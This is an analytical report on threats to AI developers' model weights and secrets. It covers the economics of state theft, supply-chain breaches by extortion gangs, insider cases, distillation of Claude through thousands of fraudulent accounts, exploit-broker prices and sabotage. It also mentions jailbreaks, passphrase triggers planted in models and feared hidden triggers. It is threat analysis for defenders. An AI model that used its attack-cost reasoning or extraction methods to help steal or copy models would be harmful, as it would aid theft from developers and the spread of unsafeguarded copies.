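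Distillation, which many Chinese developers have been accused of, is a cheaper substitute for theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation requires no access to the weights and saves the copier computing power, because the victim's machines generate the training data. Other developers can then distil from the copy. Distillation also carries less legal risk than a break-in, since Lohn says it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid distillation.

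These substitutes reduce the value of released models most. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so an unreleased model keeps more of its value, especially if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes its owner's research five times faster, which would let a lagging country jump ahead. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal use to become more valuable than sales to customers as companies approach fully automated research. States would then have strong reasons to steal these models or to stop rivals from having them.

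A stolen model may also be hard to trust. Lohn thinks China's leaders worry that foreign developers could build their worldview, or even hidden triggers, into a model. This matters little if a state only wants to study the weights, but it would be a serious problem if the state used the model in a weapon system.

### Why value is different from an attack budget

A state that has already built its tools may not have to spend $500 million to steal something worth $500 million, because it pays only the marginal cost of one more operation. RAND warns that analysts who price an attack by its total cost will overestimate what it costs such a state.

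Suppose a hacking tool cost $5 million to develop and one more operation takes $500,000 of staff time. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the victim discovers the tool and the state has to replace it. The marginal cost is then:

$500,000 + 0.1 × $5 million = $1 million

A newcomer would have to pay at least $5.5 million for the same attack. The state can therefore afford to attack targets that wouldn't be worth the money to a newcomer. RAND's tier budgets partly reflect this, since they exclude the cost of existing infrastructure.

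States also have reasons to be cautious. Stealing a frontier model could damage relations with the United States, and the developer might be able to prove the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious public service. A state that wanted to avoid exposure would have to keep the model to itself and give up most of the income. AI companies would also tighten their security after a known theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

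The best hacking teams also have other work, such as spying on foreign militaries, and hacking is only one way to get technology. Lohn says China also recruits researchers and buys data, while Chinese companies smuggle in chips. He considers China's incentives to steal AI "mixed", since it blocks American AI services at home and its companies compete with cheap models that are good enough for many purposes.

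### A worked example

Suppose a state is considering an operation against an AI developer. These assumptions are illustrative:

- The state gains four months of lead, which is the seven-month gap minus three months to put the model to use.
- It values each month at $100 million, a round number between Z.ai's and OpenAI's monthly spending.
- The chance of a complete theft is 2 percent for an OC3 operation, 10 percent for OC4 and 40 percent for OC5.
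- Each operation uses its tier's full budget.

The expected value is the average gain per attempt if the state could repeat the attempt many times. For OC4 it is:

4 months × $100 million × 0.10 = $40 million

This is four times the OC4 budget. The next table varies only the value of a month, using Z.ai's rate at the low end and OpenAI's at the high end.

| Value of one month | OC3 (budget $1 million) | OC4 (budget $10 million) | OC5 (budget $1 billion) |
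| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $18 million | $1.4 million | $7.2 million | $29 million |
| $100 million | $8 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| $1.6 billion | $128 million | $640 million | $2.56 billion |

At the low value, only the OC3 operation is worth its cost. At the middle value, OC4 is too, and at the high value, all three are. An analyst could reach any of these conclusions depending on which published spending figure they chose, so I would not trust a confident claim about what a state would spend without seeing its assumptions.

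The largest operation is worth choosing only if its net gain is higher than that of a smaller one. If a month is worth $700 million, OC5 would bring in $1.12 billion and cost $1 billion, for a net gain of $120 million. OC4 would bring in $280 million and cost $10 million, for a net gain of $270 million. With these chances of success, OC5 is the better choice only if a month is worth more than $825 million.

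The calculation also leaves out retaliation. At $100 million a month, the OC4 operation has a net gain of $30 million. A 10 percent chance of an exposure that costs the state $300 million would cancel that gain.

However, the example counts only one stolen model. If an OC5 operation kept its access for two years and took each new model as it appeared, the state would have 24 months of advantage instead of four. The expected value at $100 million a month would rise from $160 million to $960 million, almost the full budget. An operation of that size therefore makes much more sense as a way to get lasting access to a company than as a way to steal a single model.

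## What can criminals, rivals and saboteurs do without a state behind them?

Attackers without a state can't afford a two-year OC5 operation, but they can get close to an AI company through the software and suppliers it shares with other companies. In spring 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP reached the devices of two OpenAI employees, took internal files from the French developer Mistral, and stole logins across the industry. Shortly afterward, another gang claimed to have stolen from a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None of the victims has reported losing a frontier model's weights.

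### How extortion crews divide the work

An access broker gets into a company, or steals working logins, and sells that access to other criminals. A data thief copies files and threatens to publish them. A ransomware group also encrypts the victim's files and charges for the key. One crew can do all of this but doesn't have to, so people who are good at breaking in don't need to know how to negotiate a ransom.

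The theft from Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to produce training data, probably worked this way. It began with LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI models. *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that TeamPCP exploited a known flaw in Trivy, a security scanner, on 24 March 2026, and that LiteLLM's automated systems then downloaded the altered scanner without checking it. The group soon began collecting passwords and keys from LiteLLM's users. Defenders removed the malicious code within hours, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

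Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan found no clear account of how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack.

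The breach also affected Mercor's customers. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The files may have revealed how those developers train their models. Developers guard this kind of algorithmic insight closely on their own systems, but a supplier needs to know some of it to do its job.

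Analysts counted stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Almost five months later, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys still worked, 24 Канал reports, although victims had said they had replaced them all. A full OC3 budget of $1 million, which is probably far more than TeamPCP spent on the operation, would come to about $400 per organisation. That is low enough that a crew doesn't need to work out in advance which of its victims build AI.

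### From Lapsus$ in 2022 to TeamPCP in 2026

Lapsus$ became known in early 2022, when it took roughly a terabyte of data from Nvidia and then part of the source code of Microsoft's Bing and Cortana. The gang relied mostly on logins it had bought, stolen or talked people into giving up, and it openly advertised for company insiders who would sell access. Unusually for an extortion gang, it demanded that Nvidia lift a limit on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards and publish its driver code. British police arrested several people in connection with the gang, some of them teenagers.

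Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, uses similar methods. In 2023 its members got into MGM Resorts by deceiving its IT help desk, an attack the casino company said cost it about $100 million. In 2025 people claiming to represent Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, another data-theft group, began operating under a joint name. The people behind these names change, so what "Lapsus$" could do in 2022 is weak evidence of what a gang with that name can do now.

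TeamPCP is more technical. In May 2026 it hid malicious code in TanStack, a free collection of tools for building web pages, and the code reached two employee devices at OpenAI. The attackers got into some of the internal source code repositories that those employees could use. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they took only "limited credential material" and that the company found no evidence of damage to customer data or intellectual property. But the repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them and ask all its Mac users to update.

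OpenAI had already been introducing controls that would have blocked the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet. An unfinished rollout therefore exposed a developer with a serious security team. This is OpenAI's own account, although an outside forensics firm took part in the investigation.

Mistral lost more. TeamPCP offered 450 of its repositories for sale, about five gigabytes, and claimed that they contained code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system but said that the data was not part of its core repositories and that its research systems were untouched, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists some file names, such as "mistral-finetune-internal", that suggest more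 than routine code, but file names are poor evidence of what the files contain. TeamPCP also copied about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, the code-hosting company, after a GitHub employee installed a poisoned extension to a programming tool, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*.

The best evidence of how far such crews can go is an attack on the FBI. In September 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have used a zero-day in Oracle's PeopleSoft software to take two to three terabytes of records on nearly every FBI agent. Reporters verified part of a sample covering about 5,000 people. *ShinyHunters Taunts FBI With Claimed 3TB Data Theft Of Agent Records* (Leong, 2026) attributes the zero-day explanation to the group itself, while *Crypto hacking group ShinyHunters says it stole data of 5,000 FBI agents* (Protos, 2026) attributes it to an FBI spokesman. If the group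 did use a zero-day, the attack fits RAND's score of 4 out of 5 for OC3 attackers using individual zero-days.

### Would an extortion crew want model weights?

Extortion crews prefer data that is quick to sell or embarrassing to lose. Customer records are both, and the victim's lawyers immediately understand the consequences of publication.

| Victim | What the crew had | What it asked for or got |
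| --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T, 2024 (ShinyHunters) | Data on almost all of 109 million customers | A payment worth $373,646 |
| Mistral, 2026 (TeamPCP) | 450 code repositories | Up to $25,000, negotiable |
| Grafana Labs | A copy of code that was already public | A ransom, which the company refused |
| FBI, 2026 (ShinyHunters) | Records of agents and applicants | Correction or removal of an FBI report on the group |

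AT&T paid about a third of a cent per customer. TeamPCP's asking price for Mistral's code was a fifteenth of AT&T's total payment, even though the previous section's estimates put seven months of a developer's research at $126 million or more. The files may really have been unimportant, but a buyer also has no good way to check stolen training code before paying and must trust thieves who promise an exclusive sale. TeamPCP said it would publish everything if nobody bought the files within a week, which probably put more pressure on Mistral than on any outside buyer. Grafana Labs, a software company, faced an even weaker threat and refused to pay, citing the FBI's standing advice, according to The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code*.

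Weights are hard to sell for the same reasons, and very few buyers could use them, but a crew could offer to sell them back to the developer, who has the most to lose. The size of the file wouldn't necessarily prevent the theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is half of what Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor. But a frontier model's weights should be much better guarded than a supplier's database.

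What a developer should pay depends on how much the payment lowers the chance of a leak. Suppose that publication would cost the developer $500 million, that it is 90 percent likely if the developer refuses, and that it is still 50 percent likely after payment because the crew may have kept or already sold a copy. The most the payment could be worth is then:

(0.9 − 0.5) × $500 million = $200 million

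A developer might still refuse, since paying would encourage the next gang. But even 1 percent of that sum would be several times what AT&T paid, so weights are much better suited to extortion than to resale.

The main reason crews haven't done this is probably that other victims are easier. A group holding the keys to 2,500 organisations can make money from the careless ones without spending months on a guarded server. Stealing a frontier model would also attract much more attention from police and intelligence agencies than stealing a phone company's records. These are reasons to expect few attempts, but they would matter less if a crew came across the weights by accident or had a state as a customer.

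### The case of Linwei Ding

A rival wants to use what it steals, so it can be more patient than an extortion crew. An employee can also give it access without any hacking. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but did not include a model.

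Reports differ on the amount of material in the Linwei Ding case. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 in their 2025 indictment and presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages at trial.

Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

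In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict exposed "a calculated breach of trust", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The defence had argued that there was no evidence Ding meant to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government, and his lawyer told the jury that for months Ding had intended to do things he never did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

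The judge, Vince Chhabria, agreed with part of this. On 20 August 2026 he threw out all seven espionage convictions but kept the seven for trade secrets, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He had to decide what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and found the evidence for that period insufficient. Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme came later, in late 2023. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution.

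Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions are reasonable, because Ding was persistent but not very careful. He was still able to copy secrets for almost a year from one of the world's best-defended technology companies.

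The case is strong evidence that one insider can take algorithmic insights without a state's help, but weaker evidence of what a rival gains from them. Nobody has shown that Rongshu or Zhisuan built anything with the files, and Zhisuan would have needed a great deal of computing power to do so. Ding is also a biased example, since researchers can study only insiders who get caught, and a more careful one might have left no trace in a personal account.

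### Suits between AI companies

Rivals can also legally get a competitor's knowledge by hiring its staff, but the line between hiring and theft is often disputed. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. OpenAI denied any interest in other laboratories' secrets, and in February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new one. Scale AI sued Mercor, a competitor in training data, in September 2025 over documents that a former Scale employee had allegedly taken with him.

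The allegations in these suits are unproven, and companies may sue for reasons that have little to do with security, such as discouraging staff from leaving. But the suits show why a developer can't treat every leak to a rival as an intrusion. A researcher who uploads a file on the last day of work leaves a record of it, but there is no record of what they remember, and an employer usually can't forbid them to use general skills in a new job.

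### Distillation on an industrial scale

A rival can distil a model without an insider by collecting its answers through ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. But the company objected to competitors distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service and from countries where it doesn't offer the model.

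Anthropic has made three sets of accusations:

| Date in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The June figures cover 22 April to 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*) and the September figures cover May to July, so they overlap and shouldn't be added together. Both can be right if the traffic grew quickly. The June figures average 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held from 1 May to 5 June, about 128 million exchanges of the September total remain for the next eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. This fits the peak of nearly three million a day that Reuters reported in *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers,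 Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (The Business Times, 2026).

If so, most of the copying took place after Anthropic complained to the US Senate on 10 June. Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba later. The fall in the number of accounts is harder to explain. The operators may have moved to accounts with higher limits, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

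In September Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its replies, which would make those customers victims too.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the Chinese government has rejected American accusations of AI theft. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because they rest on its own account records. Anthropic also gains if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors. But OpenAI and Google also reported extraction attempts in February, according to Just Security. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*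 (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the core of those companies' AI strategy.

The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, while Anthropic alleged in its June letter that the government was complicit. A government can know about a campaign without ordering it, and companies have an obvious commercial motive to distil without orders. On the public evidence, these campaigns should be classed as the work of rivals rather than as state operations.

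Distillation also doesn't need a state's budget. If each of the 151 million answers contained 1,000 tokens and the operators paid $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $2.3 million. That is more than RAND's limit for an OC3 operation but only about an eighth of what Z.ai was spending on research computing each month in the year to mid-2025. In 2024, RAND's expert panel scored distillation just 2 out of 5 for OC3 and OC4. The panel was judging progress towards a copy of the weights, so the campaigns don't prove those scores wrong, but a company that took them to mean distillation was a minor problem would have been unprepared.

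### Why distillation is not theft of the weights

A distiller gets only the model's answers, and must still supply its own base model, engineers and computing power for training. The result is a different model with some similar abilities. The victim can also notice the traffic and close the accounts, whereas someone who has copied the weights can keep using them indefinitely.

Some reporting confuses misusing a service with breaking into a network. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks to extract models. The article was about NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April 2026 by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The methods the memorandum covers are coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions),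 according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Both are ways to misuse a service that don't require a break-in.

Kratsios accepted that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities. According to ASIS International, he was concerned that they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that the copier can deliberately remove safety protections.

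The legal position is unclear because none of the obvious laws fits well:

- Contract: Anthropic's terms forbid the practice, but it is hard to enforce them against a foreign company that signed up under false names.
- Copyright: American law protects works by human authors, and a model's answers may not qualify.
- Trade secrets: The law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, and a company can hardly call answers that it sells to the public secret. But misrepresentation is an improper way to get a secret, so the false accounts could matter.
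- Hacking: The accounts worked as the developer intended. A prosecutor would have to argue that access obtained by deception was unauthorised.

The strongest legal argument therefore concerns how the distillers got access, and a company that distilled through honest, paid accounts would be harder to sue for anything except breach of contract. A moral objection to the developers' complaint is that they trained their own models on text and images from many people who had never agreed to it. Fortune (2026) places Anthropic's accusations within a years-long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The moral objection gives some reason to avoid the word "theft", but it doesn't excuse the use of thousands of fake accounts.

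The American government has so far mostly offered developers help with detection. Under the memorandum, it will encourage them to share information, help them notice extraction and work with them on ways to hold the copiers responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, criticises the memorandum for lacking specific accountability mechanisms and for not addressing the copiers' access to advanced chips. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the memorandum, would go further. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

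### Saboteurs and opponents of AI

Most people who oppose AI development are not threat actors. Residents who object to a data centre at a planning hearing and campaigners who march outside an office are exercising their rights. Some activists block a company's doors, which may lead to arrest for trespassing but is still non-violent. A developer that puts all these people in the same threat model as arsonists will waste its guards' time and may end up spying on lawful critics.

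A few people have gone much further. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a man who had allegedly gone on to threaten the company's headquarters. These incidents required almost no money or skill, so they would count as OC1 at most on RAND's scale. That scale is a poor guide to the danger to staff because it measures progress towards a model's weights.

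Attacks on infrastructure can do more economic damage. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households, some for several days. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility in a letter whose complaints included AI's energy use. The arsonists did not target an AI developer, but data centres also depend on cables outside their fences. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies a cost of $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, a training cluster of 100,000 chips without backup power would lose $4.8 million of computing a day, or about $19 million in four days. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they would lose time and money but probably not the model.

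Hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, have mostly caused brief disruption. In November 2023, a flood of junk traffic interrupted ChatGPT. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed the attack, citing OpenAI's ties to Israel. An insider can do more lasting damage. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). His reported motive was a workplace grievance, and he needed only the access that came with the job.

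The most capable saboteurs may be criminals whose goals change. ShinyHunters normally steals for money, but it described the FBI theft as retaliation for a report on its methods and told journalists it was planning "coercion", not extortion. It already had the skills and, if its account is true, the zero-day. A group with a similar grudge against an AI company could publish stolen weights without giving the developer a ransom to negotiate.

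## How much advanced attack capability can be bought?

The attackers in the previous section mostly relied on their own skills, but those with enough money can buy tools. Researchers, brokers and spyware companies sell ways into phones, browsers and servers, mainly to governments. This complicates RAND's tiers, because a state with few good hackers can buy some of the capabilities of a leading intelligence service.

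### From a flaw to a product

A researcher who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, often for a reward, or sell it to someone who will keep it secret. Brokers buy flaws from researchers and resell them to government agencies or private organisations without telling the maker, as SecurityWeek explains. Spyware companies use some of these flaws in their products. Other firms employ researchers directly. Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws and sells tools that exploit them to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In China, disclosure rules push many discoveries towards the state, so less of the trade is visible.

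The buyer may get any of these:

- **One exploit:** code that takes advantage of a single flaw. A flaw in a firewall may be enough to get into a company's network.
- **A chain:** several exploits that work together. Phones confine each app, so an attacker who takes over the browser usually needs further exploits to escape from it and control the whole device. A one-click chain requires the victim to open something, such as a link, and a zero-click chain requires nothing from the victim.
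- **A subscription:** the seller runs the servers, provides the spyware and replaces exploits that stop working.

### What brokers offer to pay

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles the price lists that were public in early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, published its list in 2024. Zerodium's prices are older and useful mainly for comparison.

| Target | Crowdfense | Zerodium |
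| --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | $2 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chrome browser, full chain | $1.5 million (desktop) | $500,000 |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |
| Apache web server | $500,000 | $200,000–500,000 |
| Escape from a VMware or Hyper-V virtual machine | $500,000 | – |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 | – |
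| Linux, from limited to full control | $100,000 | – |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 | – |

An iPhone exploit chain costs at least 50 times as much as a firewall exploit, though the firewall may be the better way into an AI company's servers. TrendAI, which runs a programme that buys flaws to get them fixed, argues that firewalls and similar devices are underpriced for the access they give. It notes that Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times as much as a hacking contest for a phone chain, but only two to five times as much for a small-office router exploit. The router gap can be larger than that, since the contest's router prizes start at $3,000 and Crowdfense's $50,000 is almost 17 times as much.

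A simpler explanation for the low prices is that these flaws are easier to find. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days used in 2025, found that security and networking products often had basic faults, such as failing to check input properly (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026). Most firewalls and routers also can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders on laptops, so a company can face a cheap attack that it has little chance of noticing.

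Software makers are competing with the brokers. In 2025, Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double it, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). This is still less than Crowdfense's top offer, but a researcher who sells to Apple knows who will use the chain.

### Offers are not sales

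A broker's price list shows the most the broker might pay a researcher for an exploit. The final customer may pay more, because the broker needs a profit, or less, if the broker sells the same exploit to several customers. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023, but CPO Magazine notes that the range started at $200,000.

Published prices can also understate what buyers pay. Operation Zero's owner told TechCrunch that Zerodium and Crowdfense probably paid more than their lists showed. He had an interest in saying so, because his own prices looked inflated, but his claim has some earlier support. One research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's, according to the extracts in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017).

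Some advertisements are hardly evidence. Krebs on Security (2026) found that two convicted felons ran IRIS C2, a company offering million-dollar payouts, and that their earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. At the low end of the price range, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes an anonymous seller asking $17,000 for exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit chain. Crowdfense offers more than 100 times as much for such a chain, so the seller's probably didn't work as described.

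Records of actual payments are much rarer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, separates them from offers and lists these among others:

- Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, invoiced Sudan for €960,000.
- Mexico disclosed payments of $61 million in total to NSO, an Israeli spyware company.
- Azimuth Security received $900,000 for work on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

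These payments covered anything from one job on one phone to years of service, so nobody can calculate a price per flaw from them.

### How long a purchase keeps working

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, analysed more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. The researchers found no pattern in which ones survived.

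Those figures roughly fit a constant 13.5 percent risk each year that an exploit stops working. At that rate, 20 percent would fail within 18 months and 23 percent would last ten years. A chain is more fragile, because it fails when the maker fixes any of its flaws. If a chain needs three exploits and their risks are independent, the chance that it still works after *t* years is:

e^(−3t/6.9)

This gives a chain a 65 percent chance of still working after one year and a 42 percent chance after two. A state that buys one chain for a year-long operation would therefore have about a one in three chance of losing it before the operation ends. This is a good reason to pay for a subscription, which makes the seller responsible for finding replacements.

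The real risk is probably higher for an up-to-date phone. The RAND data are old, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset was small and possibly unusual. Each use of an exploit also gives researchers a chance to catch it, and AI that finds flaws may shorten the lives of exploits they miss.

### Who uses them

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could attribute 42 of the 90. For the first time, it traced more to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

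| Attacker | Confirmed or likely zero-days, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Unattributed | 48 |

Without the "likely" cases, spyware vendors lead states by only 15 zero-days to 12, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, and the 48 unattributed cases could easily reverse that lead. The count also favours vendors because they specialise in phones. Several chains that Google found in 2025 used at least three flaws, so one phone attack could add three to the count, while an attack on a firewall might add only one. The figures are good evidence that vendors supply a large share of advanced tools, but they don't show that vendors' customers run more operations than states do.

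### Spyware by subscription

NSO's Pegasus, Intellexa's Predator and Paragon's Graphite are the best-known commercial spyware products. Once the spyware is on a phone, the customer can read the owner's encrypted messages, and some products can also switch on the microphone. The customer chooses the target and reads the results, but doesn't need to understand the exploits.

In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee plus $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones. That is $115,000 a phone, far less than the price of a private exploit chain. These prices are old, but they show how sharing development costs among many customers makes expensive tools affordable.

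The vendors say they sell only to governments. Their customers have included democracies as well as authoritarian states, and investigators have repeatedly found the spyware on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. The legal pressure on the three companies has had mixed results:

- **NSO:** The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2021. In May 2025 a jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking the app's users. That October the judge cut the punitive part, which was almost all of it, to $4 million, less than Crowdfense offers for one zero-click iPhone chain. She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, which NSO had argued could put it out of business. American investors bought control of the company in the same month.
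- **Intellexa:** The US Treasury sanctioned its founder, several associates and related companies in 2024, then removed three people from the list in December 2025. Charrier and colleagues describe Intellexa as still delivering "extremely capable spyware to high paying customers".
- **Paragon:** WhatsApp accused it in January 2025 of targeting about 90 people, including journalists, and Paragon ended its contracts with Italy. Its American business continued. The US immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with the company later that year.

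Decipher's *Google* (2026) concludes that many vendors have operated unimpeded despite sanctions and publicity. Lawsuits and sanctions can still make business harder for a particular vendor, but demand remains, and a government that loses one supplier can go to another.

### Hackers for hire

A company can't openly buy Pegasus to spy on a competitor, but it can pay a private investigator who hires hackers. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked BellTroX, a small Indian company, to attacks on thousands of people and hundreds of institutions. In 2023 a New York court sentenced Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, to 80 months in prison for arranging such attacks. Prosecutors said clients had paid him more than $4.8 million over nearly five years.

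The customer of a hack-for-hire firm typically gets stolen emails or passwords and has no contact with the hackers. Firms such as BellTroX have relied mainly on phishing, so their work is closer to OC2 or OC3 than to OC4. The customer is mainly buying distance from the crime, though Azari's conviction shows that this distance doesn't protect everyone in the chain.

### The Trenchant case

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero. He became Trenchant's general manager during that period. The company had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts that promised an initial payment for each sale and further payments for follow-on support.

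In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company began an investigation and had Williams oversee it. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates, and Williams kept stealing and selling exploits while he was meeting FBI agents about the case, according to Zero Day, a newsletter by the journalist Kim Zetter. He earned more than $2.25 million from his job during those years, so high pay alone is a poor defence against insiders.

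Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The judge later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million because Williams had told the FBI that just two of the tools were worth about that much.

The contracts would have paid him about $4 million, or $500,000 per component. He estimated that the two best tools were worth an average of $17.5 million each to Trenchant, 35 times what he would have received per component. Trenchant could sell a tool to several governments, while a thief has few possible buyers and can't bargain openly. For a state that can't make such tools, an insider at a company that does may be a much cheaper source than the open market.

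The defence argued that the exploits were commercial products and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew the broker would resell them to a government. On the day Williams was sentenced, the United States sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US alleged that Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

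### Second-hand tools

Exploits can keep spreading after the first sale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a spyware vendor's customer was using in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group used the same kit against Ukrainians that summer, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The route of the leak remains unclear, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, so Williams may not be to blame.

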